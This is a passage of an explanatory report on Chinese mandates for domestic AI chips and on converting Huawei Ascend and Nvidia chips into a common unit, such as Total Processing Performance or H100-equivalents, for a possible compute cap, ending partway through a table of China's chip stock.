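# China's domestic AI chip mandates and the problem of counting unlike chips against a compute cap

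## How computing power is rated, and what a cap on it would count

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on a country's computing capacity or on the amount of computation it performs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements on advanced AI and notes that such agreements largely rely on controlling the hardware. No country is under a national compute cap. If China were, the unit used to measure it would matter a good deal, because Chinese authorities have told state-funded computing centres to use Chinese AI chips, while private firms still run both Chinese and imported ones.

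Suppose China accepted a cap and two users received the same allowance in operations per second. One is a state computing centre that may buy only Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei designs. The other is a private firm with H100s, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. If the firm fills its allowance with 10,000 H100s, the centre needs nearly 20,000 of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, to fill its own. The two then have equal rated computing power, but they may need very different amounts of time to train the same model. The gap depends partly on what counts as an operation and partly on how much of a chip's rated speed its owner can use.

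### Operations and number formats

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers. A language model consists mostly of such tables, called its weights, and both training and running the model consist mostly of multiplying them by other tables. Each number in the result is a sum of many products, so the chip's basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By convention the industry counts this as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the American rule that limits chip exports, follow the same convention. A trillion such operations per second on floating-point numbers (numbers stored in something like scientific notation) is one teraFLOPS, and a thousand teraFLOPS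 is one petaFLOPS.

How fast a chip can do this depends on the length of the numbers. An FP16 number takes 16 bits of storage, an FP8 number 8 and an FP4 number 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less time to fetch from memory, so the same silicon can process more of them per second. According to NVIDIA (2022), FP8 on the H100 needs half the storage of FP16 and has twice the throughput. FP4 can double the rate again. The Ascend 950 reaches 1 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 2 petaFLOPS in FP4, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

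Using fewer bits reduces precision. Sixteen bits can encode 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Engineers can often compress a finished model's weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, but training tolerates low precision less well, and the H100 has special circuitry and software that switch between FP8 and 16-bit calculation layer by layer. An FP4 rating is therefore mostly relevant to running finished models.

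If a cap is set in operations per second without naming a number format, it is unclear how much of the cap the centre uses. The same 20,000 Ascend chips perform about 20 quintillion operations per second in FP8 and about 40 quintillion in FP4.

Datasheet speeds can also be misleading. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 3,958 in FP8, but both figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros. It works when the software has arranged the weights so that, typically, two of every four are zero. Without it, the speeds halve to about 990 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. These lower figures, called dense rates, are the ones to compare, since most models do not have half their weights set to zero.

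### Total Processing Performance and the H100-equivalent

American export officials ran into the same ambiguity. Their first rule on AI chips, of October 2022, multiplied bits by trillions of operations per second, and a commenter objected that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and in 2023 put a more exact measure in its place, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

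TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulates the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and the Bureau uses the highest figure the manufacturer claims. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied. The 2 in the formula reflects the industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Only rates for dense matrices count. If a chip scores differently in different number formats, its TPP is the highest score, and if it has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of their scores.

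The H100 performs 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The FP8 rate gives nearly the same result, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves. Using the sparse FP16 figure from the product page by mistake would give 31,664, and the firm would be counted as having about twice as many chips as it owns.

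A chip's rating in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by the H100's, 15,840. The Ascend 950's TPP is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, or 0.51 H100-equivalents, so the centre's chip count is 10,000 × 15,840 ÷ 8,000 = 19,800. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses the same unit but rates the H100 at 989 teraFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 15,824, an immaterial difference of 0.1%.

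TPP does not fully correct for differences in number format. Suppose one chip runs FP16 at 990 teraFLOPS and FP8 at twice that speed, while another also runs FP16 at 990 teraFLOPS but has no fast FP8 circuits, so it does 8-bit work at the 16-bit speed. Both have a TPP of 15,840, so a cap in H100-equivalents would count them equally, even though the first chip does twice as much work on a model that tolerates FP8.

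### What the rating leaves out

TPP is a measure of rated performance, the most that a chip could do if its arithmetic circuits were never idle. Delivered performance is the useful work that comes out on a real task. The largest reason for the gap between them is usually memory. Weights sit in memory chips beside the processor, and the processor can work only as fast as the numbers arrive. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, set this out with what engineers call the roofline model:

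achievable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak speed, B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I the number of operations the task performs for each byte it fetches. The rating is a fair guide to performance when I is high, because arithmetic speed is then the limit, but it may be a very poor guide when I is low and memory bandwidth is the limit.

Serving a model involves both situations. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, so it fetches each weight once and uses it for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and must fetch the weights again for each token.

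A model with 70 billion weights in FP8 takes up 70 gigabytes. Writing one token for one user means fetching all 70 gigabytes and performing about 140 billion operations, so I is 2 operations per byte. An H100 fetches 3.35 terabytes per second, which allows about 48 tokens per second and uses a third of one percent of its FP8 rating. Prefill for a 2,000-token prompt performs about 4,000 operations per byte of weights, far above the roughly 590 at which the H100's arithmetic becomes the limit.

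Operators narrow the gap by decoding for many users together, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each user. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip must re-read at every step. Patel and Singh calculate that for LLaMA-3 70B, an open model of this size, one user's cache reaches 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. Sharing the weights among users doesn't shrink these caches, and the review concludes that this part of decoding stays memory-bound at any batch size.

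Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same compute die and therefore the same TPP. Epoch AI lists memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second for the 950PR, which Huawei intends for prefill, and 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT. By the arithmetic above, if the centre's 19,800 chips were all 950PRs, their combined decode ceiling would be about 5 percent below that of the firm's 10,000 H100s. If they were all 950DTs, it would be about 2.4 times the firm's. All three fleets would count as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The decode figures are ceilings, not measurements, and they leave out the key-value cache, but they show that a rating in operations can overstate or understate the Chinese chip relative to the H100.

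Training, like prefill, processes long stretches of text at once and requires heavy arithmetic. But training a frontier model also requires tens of thousands of chips to work on a single calculation and constantly exchange results. The links between chips are slower than each chip's own memory. An H100's links carry 900 gigabytes per second to neighbouring chips, while its memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second. At this scale, as Epoch AI describes, the compute engines sit idle until data arrives. A training run's utilization is the share of its chips' rated operations that goes into the model's own calculations.

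Failures reduce useful computing further. If one chip or cable breaks, the whole run may stop, and the operator restarts it from the last saved copy and redoes the work done since. A run's productive time is the share of elapsed time in which it makes new progress.

Software also matters, because it determines how the work is divided and how well fetching and calculating overlap. Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so it expects Huawei's chips to deliver less than their H100-equivalents suggest. Epoch AI does not attach a number to this judgement that could be used in a conversion.

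Export officials no longer rely on TPP alone either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for sales to China only of chips with a TPP below 21,000 (about 1.33 H100-equivalents) and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### A cap on capacity and a cap on work

So far the allowance has been a speed, in operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement can set its threshold either as a speed or as a total number of operations. The abbreviations are easy to confuse: FLOP is an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, which datasheets write FLOPS, is a rate. A capacity cap limits the speed of the chips that a country has installed. A use cap limits the work done with them, for example the total operations in one training run. The two are connected by time:

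work done = rated speed × utilization × productive time × seconds elapsed

The firm's 10,000 H100s have a rated speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FP16 operations per second. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so at full rating the firm could perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If, for illustration, it achieves 35 percent utilization and 90 percent productive time, the model receives 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Public estimates of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has not confirmed, are around 10²⁵ operations.

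Now suppose that the centre has the same rated speed but achieves only 20 percent utilization. In the same ninety days its model receives 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the centre would have to run for about 158 days in total to match the firm. A capacity cap would not give the centre a larger allowance to make up for this, because installing the chips uses up the allowance even if they work badly or stand idle.

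A use cap could affect the centre quite differently depending on what it counts. If it counts the operations that go into the model, both users may train a model of the same size, but the centre needs more time and electricity because of its poorer utilization. If it counts rated speed multiplied by hours of running, which is easier to check, the centre's wasted operations also use up its allowance, leaving it at the same disadvantage as under the capacity cap. Number format again affects the count, since an 8-bit operation could count as one operation or, weighted by bit length as in TPP, as half of a 16-bit one.

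A capacity cap does not limit how much computation a single run can use, because a user with a tenth of the chips can run them ten times as long. The firm's ninety-day run would take 1,000 H100s about two and a half years, assuming the same utilization. A use cap on single runs limits the computation in each run, but it does not limit the number of runs unless it also caps the yearly total.

Checking a capacity cap mostly means finding and counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the firm's cluster is roughly at that threshold. Checking a use cap requires knowing what the chips were doing, and the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include methods such as on-site inspectors and rerunning declared workloads.

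### No national cap is in force

Neither kind of cap applies to China today, and governments have not agreed to negotiate one. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures that would not restrain either country's AI development and have no verification or enforcement. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding,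 and quotes President Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

A clause in the American export rule of January 2026 is the closest thing in force to a compute cap. For each product, an exporter must show that the total TPP sent to China and Macau is no more than half of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States. The clause does not limit how much computing power China may own, and it does not count Huawei's chips.

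## What Chinese authorities have ordered, and how it is known

The state computing centre in the example above buys only Chinese chips because the authorities require it to. The authorities have published little about such requirements, so it is hard to establish how many real centres face one. Most public information about the strictest orders, which bar foreign chips or set a minimum share of Chinese ones, comes from journalists quoting unnamed people. The published national texts are milder, certifying some Chinese chips for state buyers and asking developers to adapt their models to domestic hardware.

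| Date | Measure | Who it affects | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Target of more than half domestic computing chips | New AI computing centres in Shanghai | Published city plan |
| August 2025 | Pressure to avoid Nvidia's H20 | Large technology companies | Press reports |
| August 2025 | More than half domestic chips | Public data centres | Press reports |
| September 2025 | Order to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | Three unnamed people |
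| November 2025 | Ban on foreign AI chips | Data centres with any state funds | Two unnamed people |
| December 2025 | Huawei and Cambricon added to the Xinchuang list | Ministries, state companies, public institutions | Financial Times report |
| January 2026 | No H200 purchases unless necessary | Technology companies | Unnamed people |
| 22 May 2026 | Guidance to adapt models to domestic chips | Model developers | Named spokesperson |
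| 26 May 2026 | Security certification of nine chips | Government and other state buyers | Published announcement |
| June 2026 | Draft network with at least 80% domestic technology | Data centres run mostly by state telecom firms | Unnamed people |
| September 2026 | Call for more adaptation to domestic chips | Telecom and computing industry | Published five-year plan |

### Pressure on technology companies

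The pressure in 2025 began with the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia sold in China to comply with American export limits. Goreja's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions* reports that Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia's representatives over suspected security flaws in the chip, then urged technology firms to halt their orders. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* reports that in August the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wanted Alibaba and ByteDance to explain why they had chosen the H20 over Chinese products. State media called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Neither article cites a written ban on the H20, but the pressure seems to have had the same effect. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips* dates a de facto block on H20 sales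 to around August.

In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. The Financial Times attributed this to three people familiar with the matter. Its story originally referred to "all" Nvidia AI chips, but the newspaper later removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The instruction therefore concerned only the RTX Pro 6000D, though several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of these chips.

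In January 2026 Washington formally approved exports to China of the H200, which delivers roughly six times the performance of the H20. The same week, people briefed on the matter told Reuters that Chinese officials had summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary, and that the authorities had told customs agents not to let it into the country. One of these people called the instruction "basically a ban for now", according to Asia Financial. The officials gave no reasons and did not say how long it would last.

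Officials had also been considering a softer rule, according to insiders cited in The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. It would have made mixed fleets official policy by requiring anyone who bought H200s to buy a set percentage of Chinese AI chips as well.

The reported instructions to private firms apply to new purchases and do not require companies without state funding to remove the Nvidia chips they already run. This is one reason private fleets remain mixed.

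### Rules for data centres with public money

Data centres built with public money face stricter rules. Shanghai's computing plan of March 2024 set a target for more than half of the computing chips in the city's new AI computing centres to be domestic by 2025. In August 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the authorities had asked public computing centres across the country to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers. Shanghai published its target, but the national rule is known only from press reports.

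"More than half" could refer to the number of chips, the money spent on them or their computing power. A centre with 50 Ascend 950s and 50 H100s has as many Chinese chips as foreign ones, but only about a third of its Total Processing Performance is Chinese. To reach half by that measure, it would need about 99 Ascend 950s alongside its 50 H100s.

On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported a much stricter rule, in a story reprinted by Deccan Chronicle as *China Bans Foreign AI Chips From State-Funded Data Centres, Sources Say*. Two people familiar with the matter said that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete must remove any foreign chips already installed and cancel plans to buy more. The authorities decide on more advanced projects case by case. The guidance covers Nvidia's H20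 as well as the more powerful B200 and H200, which American rules then kept out of China but which were widely available there on the grey market.

The rule applies widely because most data centres in China have received some form of state funding, according to Reuters. Its review of government tenders found that AI data centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. The rule can also apply to private companies. One of the sources described a facility in a northwestern province that a private technology company was developing with state funds and had planned to equip with Nvidia chips. The project stopped before construction began.

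Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces, and did not identify the regulators that had issued it. The Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, did not respond to Reuters. Reuters also does not explain how officials measure 30% completion, so it is unclear how the guidance applies to a site whose buildings are finished but whose servers have not arrived.

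Later reporting suggests the ban spread. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia products were already barred from state-backed data centres, according to The Standard's *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports*. The Financial Times's sources were again unnamed, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Even a nationwide ban would leave some foreign chips in state data centres, because the November guidance, as Reuters described it, covers new and unfinished projects. A centre that opened in 2023 with Nvidia chips may still be running them, and one that was 60% complete in November 2025 may have received permission to keep its foreign chips. A compute cap would therefore require converting between Chinese and foreign chips at some state centres, as it would at private firms.

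### The two approval lists

Two lists address which Chinese chips state buyers should choose, a question that a ban on foreign chips leaves open. The lists have different issuers and include different companies.

In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added AI processors to the procurement list of Xinchuang, a long-running programme to replace foreign hardware and software in state IT systems. Domestic AI chips had never been on the official list before, according to the Financial Times report summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*. The approved suppliers were Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, and none were foreign. Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* reports that the list was to go to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions.

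The other list comes from an official document. On 26 May 2026 two state evaluation centres released the "Announcement of Safety and Reliability Evaluation Results (No. 2, 2026)", in which nine Chinese AI chips received Level I certification, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement*. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) also cites the official statement. The certificates last three years. The chips are Huawei's Ascend 310 and Ascend 910, Alibaba's Zhenwu M530 and M890, and one chip each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads.

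Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the certification as a de facto catalogue for government agencies, central state-owned enterprises and other bodies covered by Xinchuang. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, notes that it omits Cambricon, often called "China's Nvidia", which was on the December list. Kunlunxin, a chip company backed by the search firm Baidu, is also missing. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies can choose whether to submit products for testing, so a company's absence does not mean that its chips failed.

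The Ascend 950, the chip in the example above, is not among the nine. A state body that bought only from the May list would have to use older Ascends or another maker's chips, at least until the evaluation centres certified the 950. The certification covers security and reliability, so it does not measure how approved chips compare in computing power.

### The draft national network

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that China was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. According to Constantin's summary, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026), the NDRC leads the plan. The state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites, which would form a single network by 2028. Domestic suppliers would provide at least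 80% of the core technology, including AI chips.

The state would put up most of the money by issuing very long-dated bonds and drawing on its own investment funds, while banks and private investors would supply the rest, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. The total does not include private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan* reports that power grid upgrades could push the cost beyond 5 trillion yuan.

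The draft's 80% floor may not require 80% of a centre's AI chips to be Chinese. Suppose a centre spends half of its equipment budget on AI chips and half on Chinese servers, storage and networking equipment. If the share is measured by cost, the centre meets the floor when 60% of its chip spending goes to Chinese makers. It could spend the other 40% on Nvidia chips, if other rules allowed it. The reports do not say whether planners would measure the share by cost, by number of items or separately for each type of equipment.

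No published plan or press account up to early December 2026 shows that the government has adopted the 80% floor. On 18 June, about a week after the Bloomberg report, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao told a press conference that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, while the government would coordinate and provide policy guidance. *中国发布丨国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), an account of these remarks on the state news site 中国网, does not mention a domestic share. In July the NDRC cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan in new computing-network investment between 2026 and 2030 and urged projects to match demand, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). The 4 trillion yuan is twice the figure in the draft, but the two totals may not cover the same things.

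The official plans that followed support domestic chips in more general terms:

- On 7 September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its five-year plan for the information and communications industry. It calls for large computing clusters and more adaptation to domestic chips, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度*. City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push* adds that the plan does not guarantee independence from foreign technology.
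- On 23 October the Communist Party's cyberspace commission issued a national plan for digital development with 12 main indicators, which the technology site IT之家's *《国家信息化"十五五"规划》发布* lists in full. They include internet access, the energy efficiency of new data centres and research spending, but not the share of domestic chips.
- In late November the ministry, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration jointly issued a roadmap for computing networks up to 2030. It includes clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and greater technological independence, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026), which does not mention an 80% requirement.

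The government could still apply the floor without publishing it. The Standard reported in September 2026 that the commission overseeing state-owned enterprises had surveyed state data centres' use of network switches from the American company Broadcom. It found that Broadcom could account for as much as 90% of the switches in use, so it was considering informal guidance to use fewer of them. If officials handled the 80% floor the same way, outsiders might learn of it only from leaks or from the equipment that centres buy.

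### What "domestic" means

The reported orders never define a domestic chip. In practice they sort chips by brand, treating Nvidia, AMD and Intel as foreign and Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba as domestic. The May certification likewise covers chips designed by Chinese companies. Neither classification establishes where a chip's parts were made.

Huawei designed the Ascend 910C and sells it under its own brand, but the chip's most valuable components came from abroad. Epoch AI reports that engineers who opened the chip package found logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea.

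Other Chinese chip companies besides Huawei have depended on foreign factories. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* describes new American restrictions on Chinese designers' use of Samsung and TSMC. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and moved them to older manufacturing processes, according to Reuters reporting cited in Mint's *China's AI race*. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Chinese designers are now turning to suppliers at home and developing key technologies themselves.

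Chinese government procurement uses a separate test based on where a product is made. Under a notice from the State Council, China's cabinet, the criteria are whether Chinese-made components account for a set share of the product's component cost, whether key components are made in China, and whether key production steps take place there. The brand's home country is not decisive. In its bid documents for a 2026 tender for exam-room equipment in Shanghai (*2026 年长宁区标准化考点设备更新、增补公开招标项目*), the local supplier 上海申腾信息技术有限公司 declared that computers from the Taiwanese company Asus are domestic products because they are made at a plant in Kunshan, near Shanghai.

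The two approaches can give opposite answers. An Asus computer made in Kunshan may qualify as domestic by place of production, while an Ascend 910C with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory might not, depending on which components count as key and what cost share applies. Reports on the November guidance do not mention the State Council's test, so it is unclear whether the data centre rules use it.

A compute cap would not need to weight a chip by where it was made, since an operation on a TSMC die is the same as one on a Chinese die. Origin matters more for counting chips. An inspector who estimated the number of Ascends from Chinese factory output would miss those with dies made in Taiwan, while one who relied on import records might miss those with dies made in China.

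### Arguments for and against the mandates

The government's main stated reason for promoting domestic chips is control over its own technology. On 22 May 2026 Li Chao said that the NDRC was guiding Chinese AI models to adapt more to domestic computing chips, so that China could develop quickly while keeping control of the technology. His remarks appear in *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the national engineering research centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The five-year plan for electronics manufacturing, published in September, makes the same case for the whole chip supply chain. One of its tasks is to solve "choke points", the parts of the supply chain that other countries can cut off, according to an analyst quoted in Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*. Agarwal's *China turns to domestic AI chips* likewise describes the December procurement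 list as an effort to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

Supporters also argue that Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve. Developers accustomed to Nvidia's software have been reluctant to switch, and a mandate guarantees Chinese makers some buyers. In Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, technology analyst Ma Jihua says customer feedback can improve the chips' performance, software compatibility and stability. The article's example is a model that the Chinese company SenseTime released in November 2026, with support from more than ten Chinese chipmakers on the first day. This shows that chipmakers can prepare for a model in advance, but the article does not report how fast the model runs on each chip.

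American policy has strengthened the argument about dependence. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced rules that bar data centres outside the United States from providing Chinese clients with significant computing power without a licence. The Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia to domestic suppliers, four people told Reuters. The American rules prompted this shift, so a growing share of Chinese chips in private fleets is not by itself evidence that a Chinese mandate applies to those fleets.

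Critics' most immediate objection is the shortage of Chinese chips. The sources who described the three companies' plans said domestic production cannot keep pace with demand. The makers of the nine certified chips compete for limited capacity at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, whose factories ran at more than 93% of capacity in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If state centres must buy Chinese chips, they compete for them with private firms that can no longer get enough from Nvidia. Reuters noted in November 2025 that the ban could also widen the gap in AI computing power between China and the United States.

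Another objection is that Chinese chips are harder to use. Shi Tianhui, co-founder of the Chinese AI infrastructure company Qingcheng Jizhi, calls domestic computing hardware hard to use and inefficient. In *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發、客戶買單意願高*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he says many customers struggle to run the machines they bought efficiently because the software is immature. His company has an interest in saying so, but a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has also said that moving models between different chips is costly because their designs and software remain relatively closed.

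There is also a risk of waste. In November 2026 Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, criticised AI computing centres built by companies with local government backing. It said some had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with newer models, even though advanced computing power was scarce. It put nationwide data centre rack occupancy at 71.4% at the end of June and warned that centres without enough business would struggle to recover their costs. The Korea Times' account does not say whether the weak chips were Chinese, so the criticism may concern poor planning more than the mandates. The occupancy figure also covers older data centres, many of which are unsuitable for AI servers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

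Officials have not answered these objections point by point. The NDRC says projects should match demand to avoid waste, and it wants developers to adapt their models to domestic chips to address the software problem. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee under the industry ministry, acknowledged to a Chinese newspaper that domestic servers still lag behind those of the world's leading companies and that supply may fall short of demand through 2030, but he still wants chip policy to put technological independence first, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

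## Estimates of the mixed Chinese chip fleet

Nobody has published a register of the AI chips in China, so anyone dividing a national allowance would have to start from estimates. Market research firms count the chips shipped each year. Independent analysts add up factory output, legal imports and smuggled chips. Chinese ministries announce a national total in operations per second without explaining how they calculate it. The estimates are fairly close on how many chips Huawei makes but differ much more on imported chips. Two estimates with the same number of chips can also differ on how much computing power those chips have.

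### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, 1.65 million of them from Chinese makers, according to HWSW's *Megcsipkedték a kínai gyártók az Nvidiát a helyi piacon*. The breakdown by maker in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives Nvidia 2.2 million, Huawei 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000 and AMD 160,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends that year, close to the shipment figure, though production and shipments can differ. Sources disagree more about the smaller makers. Cambricon shipped 116,000 chips according to Tom's Hardware and 142,000 according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

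Estimates of market share vary more. IDC puts Nvidia's 2025 share at 55%, while the investment bank Bernstein puts it at 40%. TrendForce puts the share of all foreign suppliers at only 34% of China's AI server market, as Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. For 2026, TrendForce has at different times forecast a Chinese share of about 50%, nearly 80% and nearly 90%. These forecasts differ partly because the figure of nearly 80% is a share of AI servers and includes chips that internet companies design for themselves, while the other two are shares of high-end AI chips.

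IDC counted 2.008 million chips for the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The Nvidia figure is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that the company's share in China was zero, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators there in those six months. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether it had included smuggled ones. This matters for a compute cap because 678,000 H20s would be worth about 100,000 H100-equivalents, while the same number of B200s, a much faster chip that smugglers favour, would be worth about 1.7 million.

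### Counting Ascends from their memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It estimates this from the supply of memory, because Huawei can make more processors than it can equip. Fast AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor, and the United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Epoch AI therefore asks where Huawei could get memory and how many chips each source could support:

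- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower type of memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT probably supplies
- 430,000 of the older Ascend 910C, with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The stockpile calculation rests on several assumptions. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which makes 166 million gigabytes. The chips Huawei produced in late 2024 and 2025 contained about 97 million gigabytes, but if one package in five fails, Huawei used 122 million. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would equip 350,000 chips at 128 gigabytes each, or 280,000 after the same packaging losses. The other 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in the estimate depend on HBM that Huawei smuggled in during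 2025.

The smuggling figures are much less reliable. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, converts the excess revenue into a quantity of memory by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

Half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT could plausibly make enough memory for hundreds of thousands of them. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year, but the match is weak confirmation because both figures draw on Huawei's plans. The target looks demanding, since IDC counted 572,000 chips shipped in the first half and Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second.

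Epoch AI values the 1.5 million Ascend chips at 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.59 each. Each 950 counts as about 0.5 and each 910C as about 0.8. Nvidia's estimated 2026 output is 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.9 each. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate.

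Other ways of rating the chips give different gaps. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that if no American chips reached China, the United States would gain 21 or 49 times as much computing power as China from chips produced in 2026, depending on whether Nvidia's Blackwell generation was rated in FP4 or FP8. Counting only Ascends with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in operations per second, but only 71 times in memory bandwidth.

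### Chips already in China

An allowance would apply to the stock of chips, not to a year's shipments. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the stock that Chinese users can access at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these are in data centres abroad. The table breaks down the total. The chip count in the smuggled row comes from an Epoch AI comparison, and the other figures are ChinaTalk's.

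| Part of the fleet | Chips | H100-equivalents | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800 | 435,000 | 217,000 | 0.50 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 | 0.62 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
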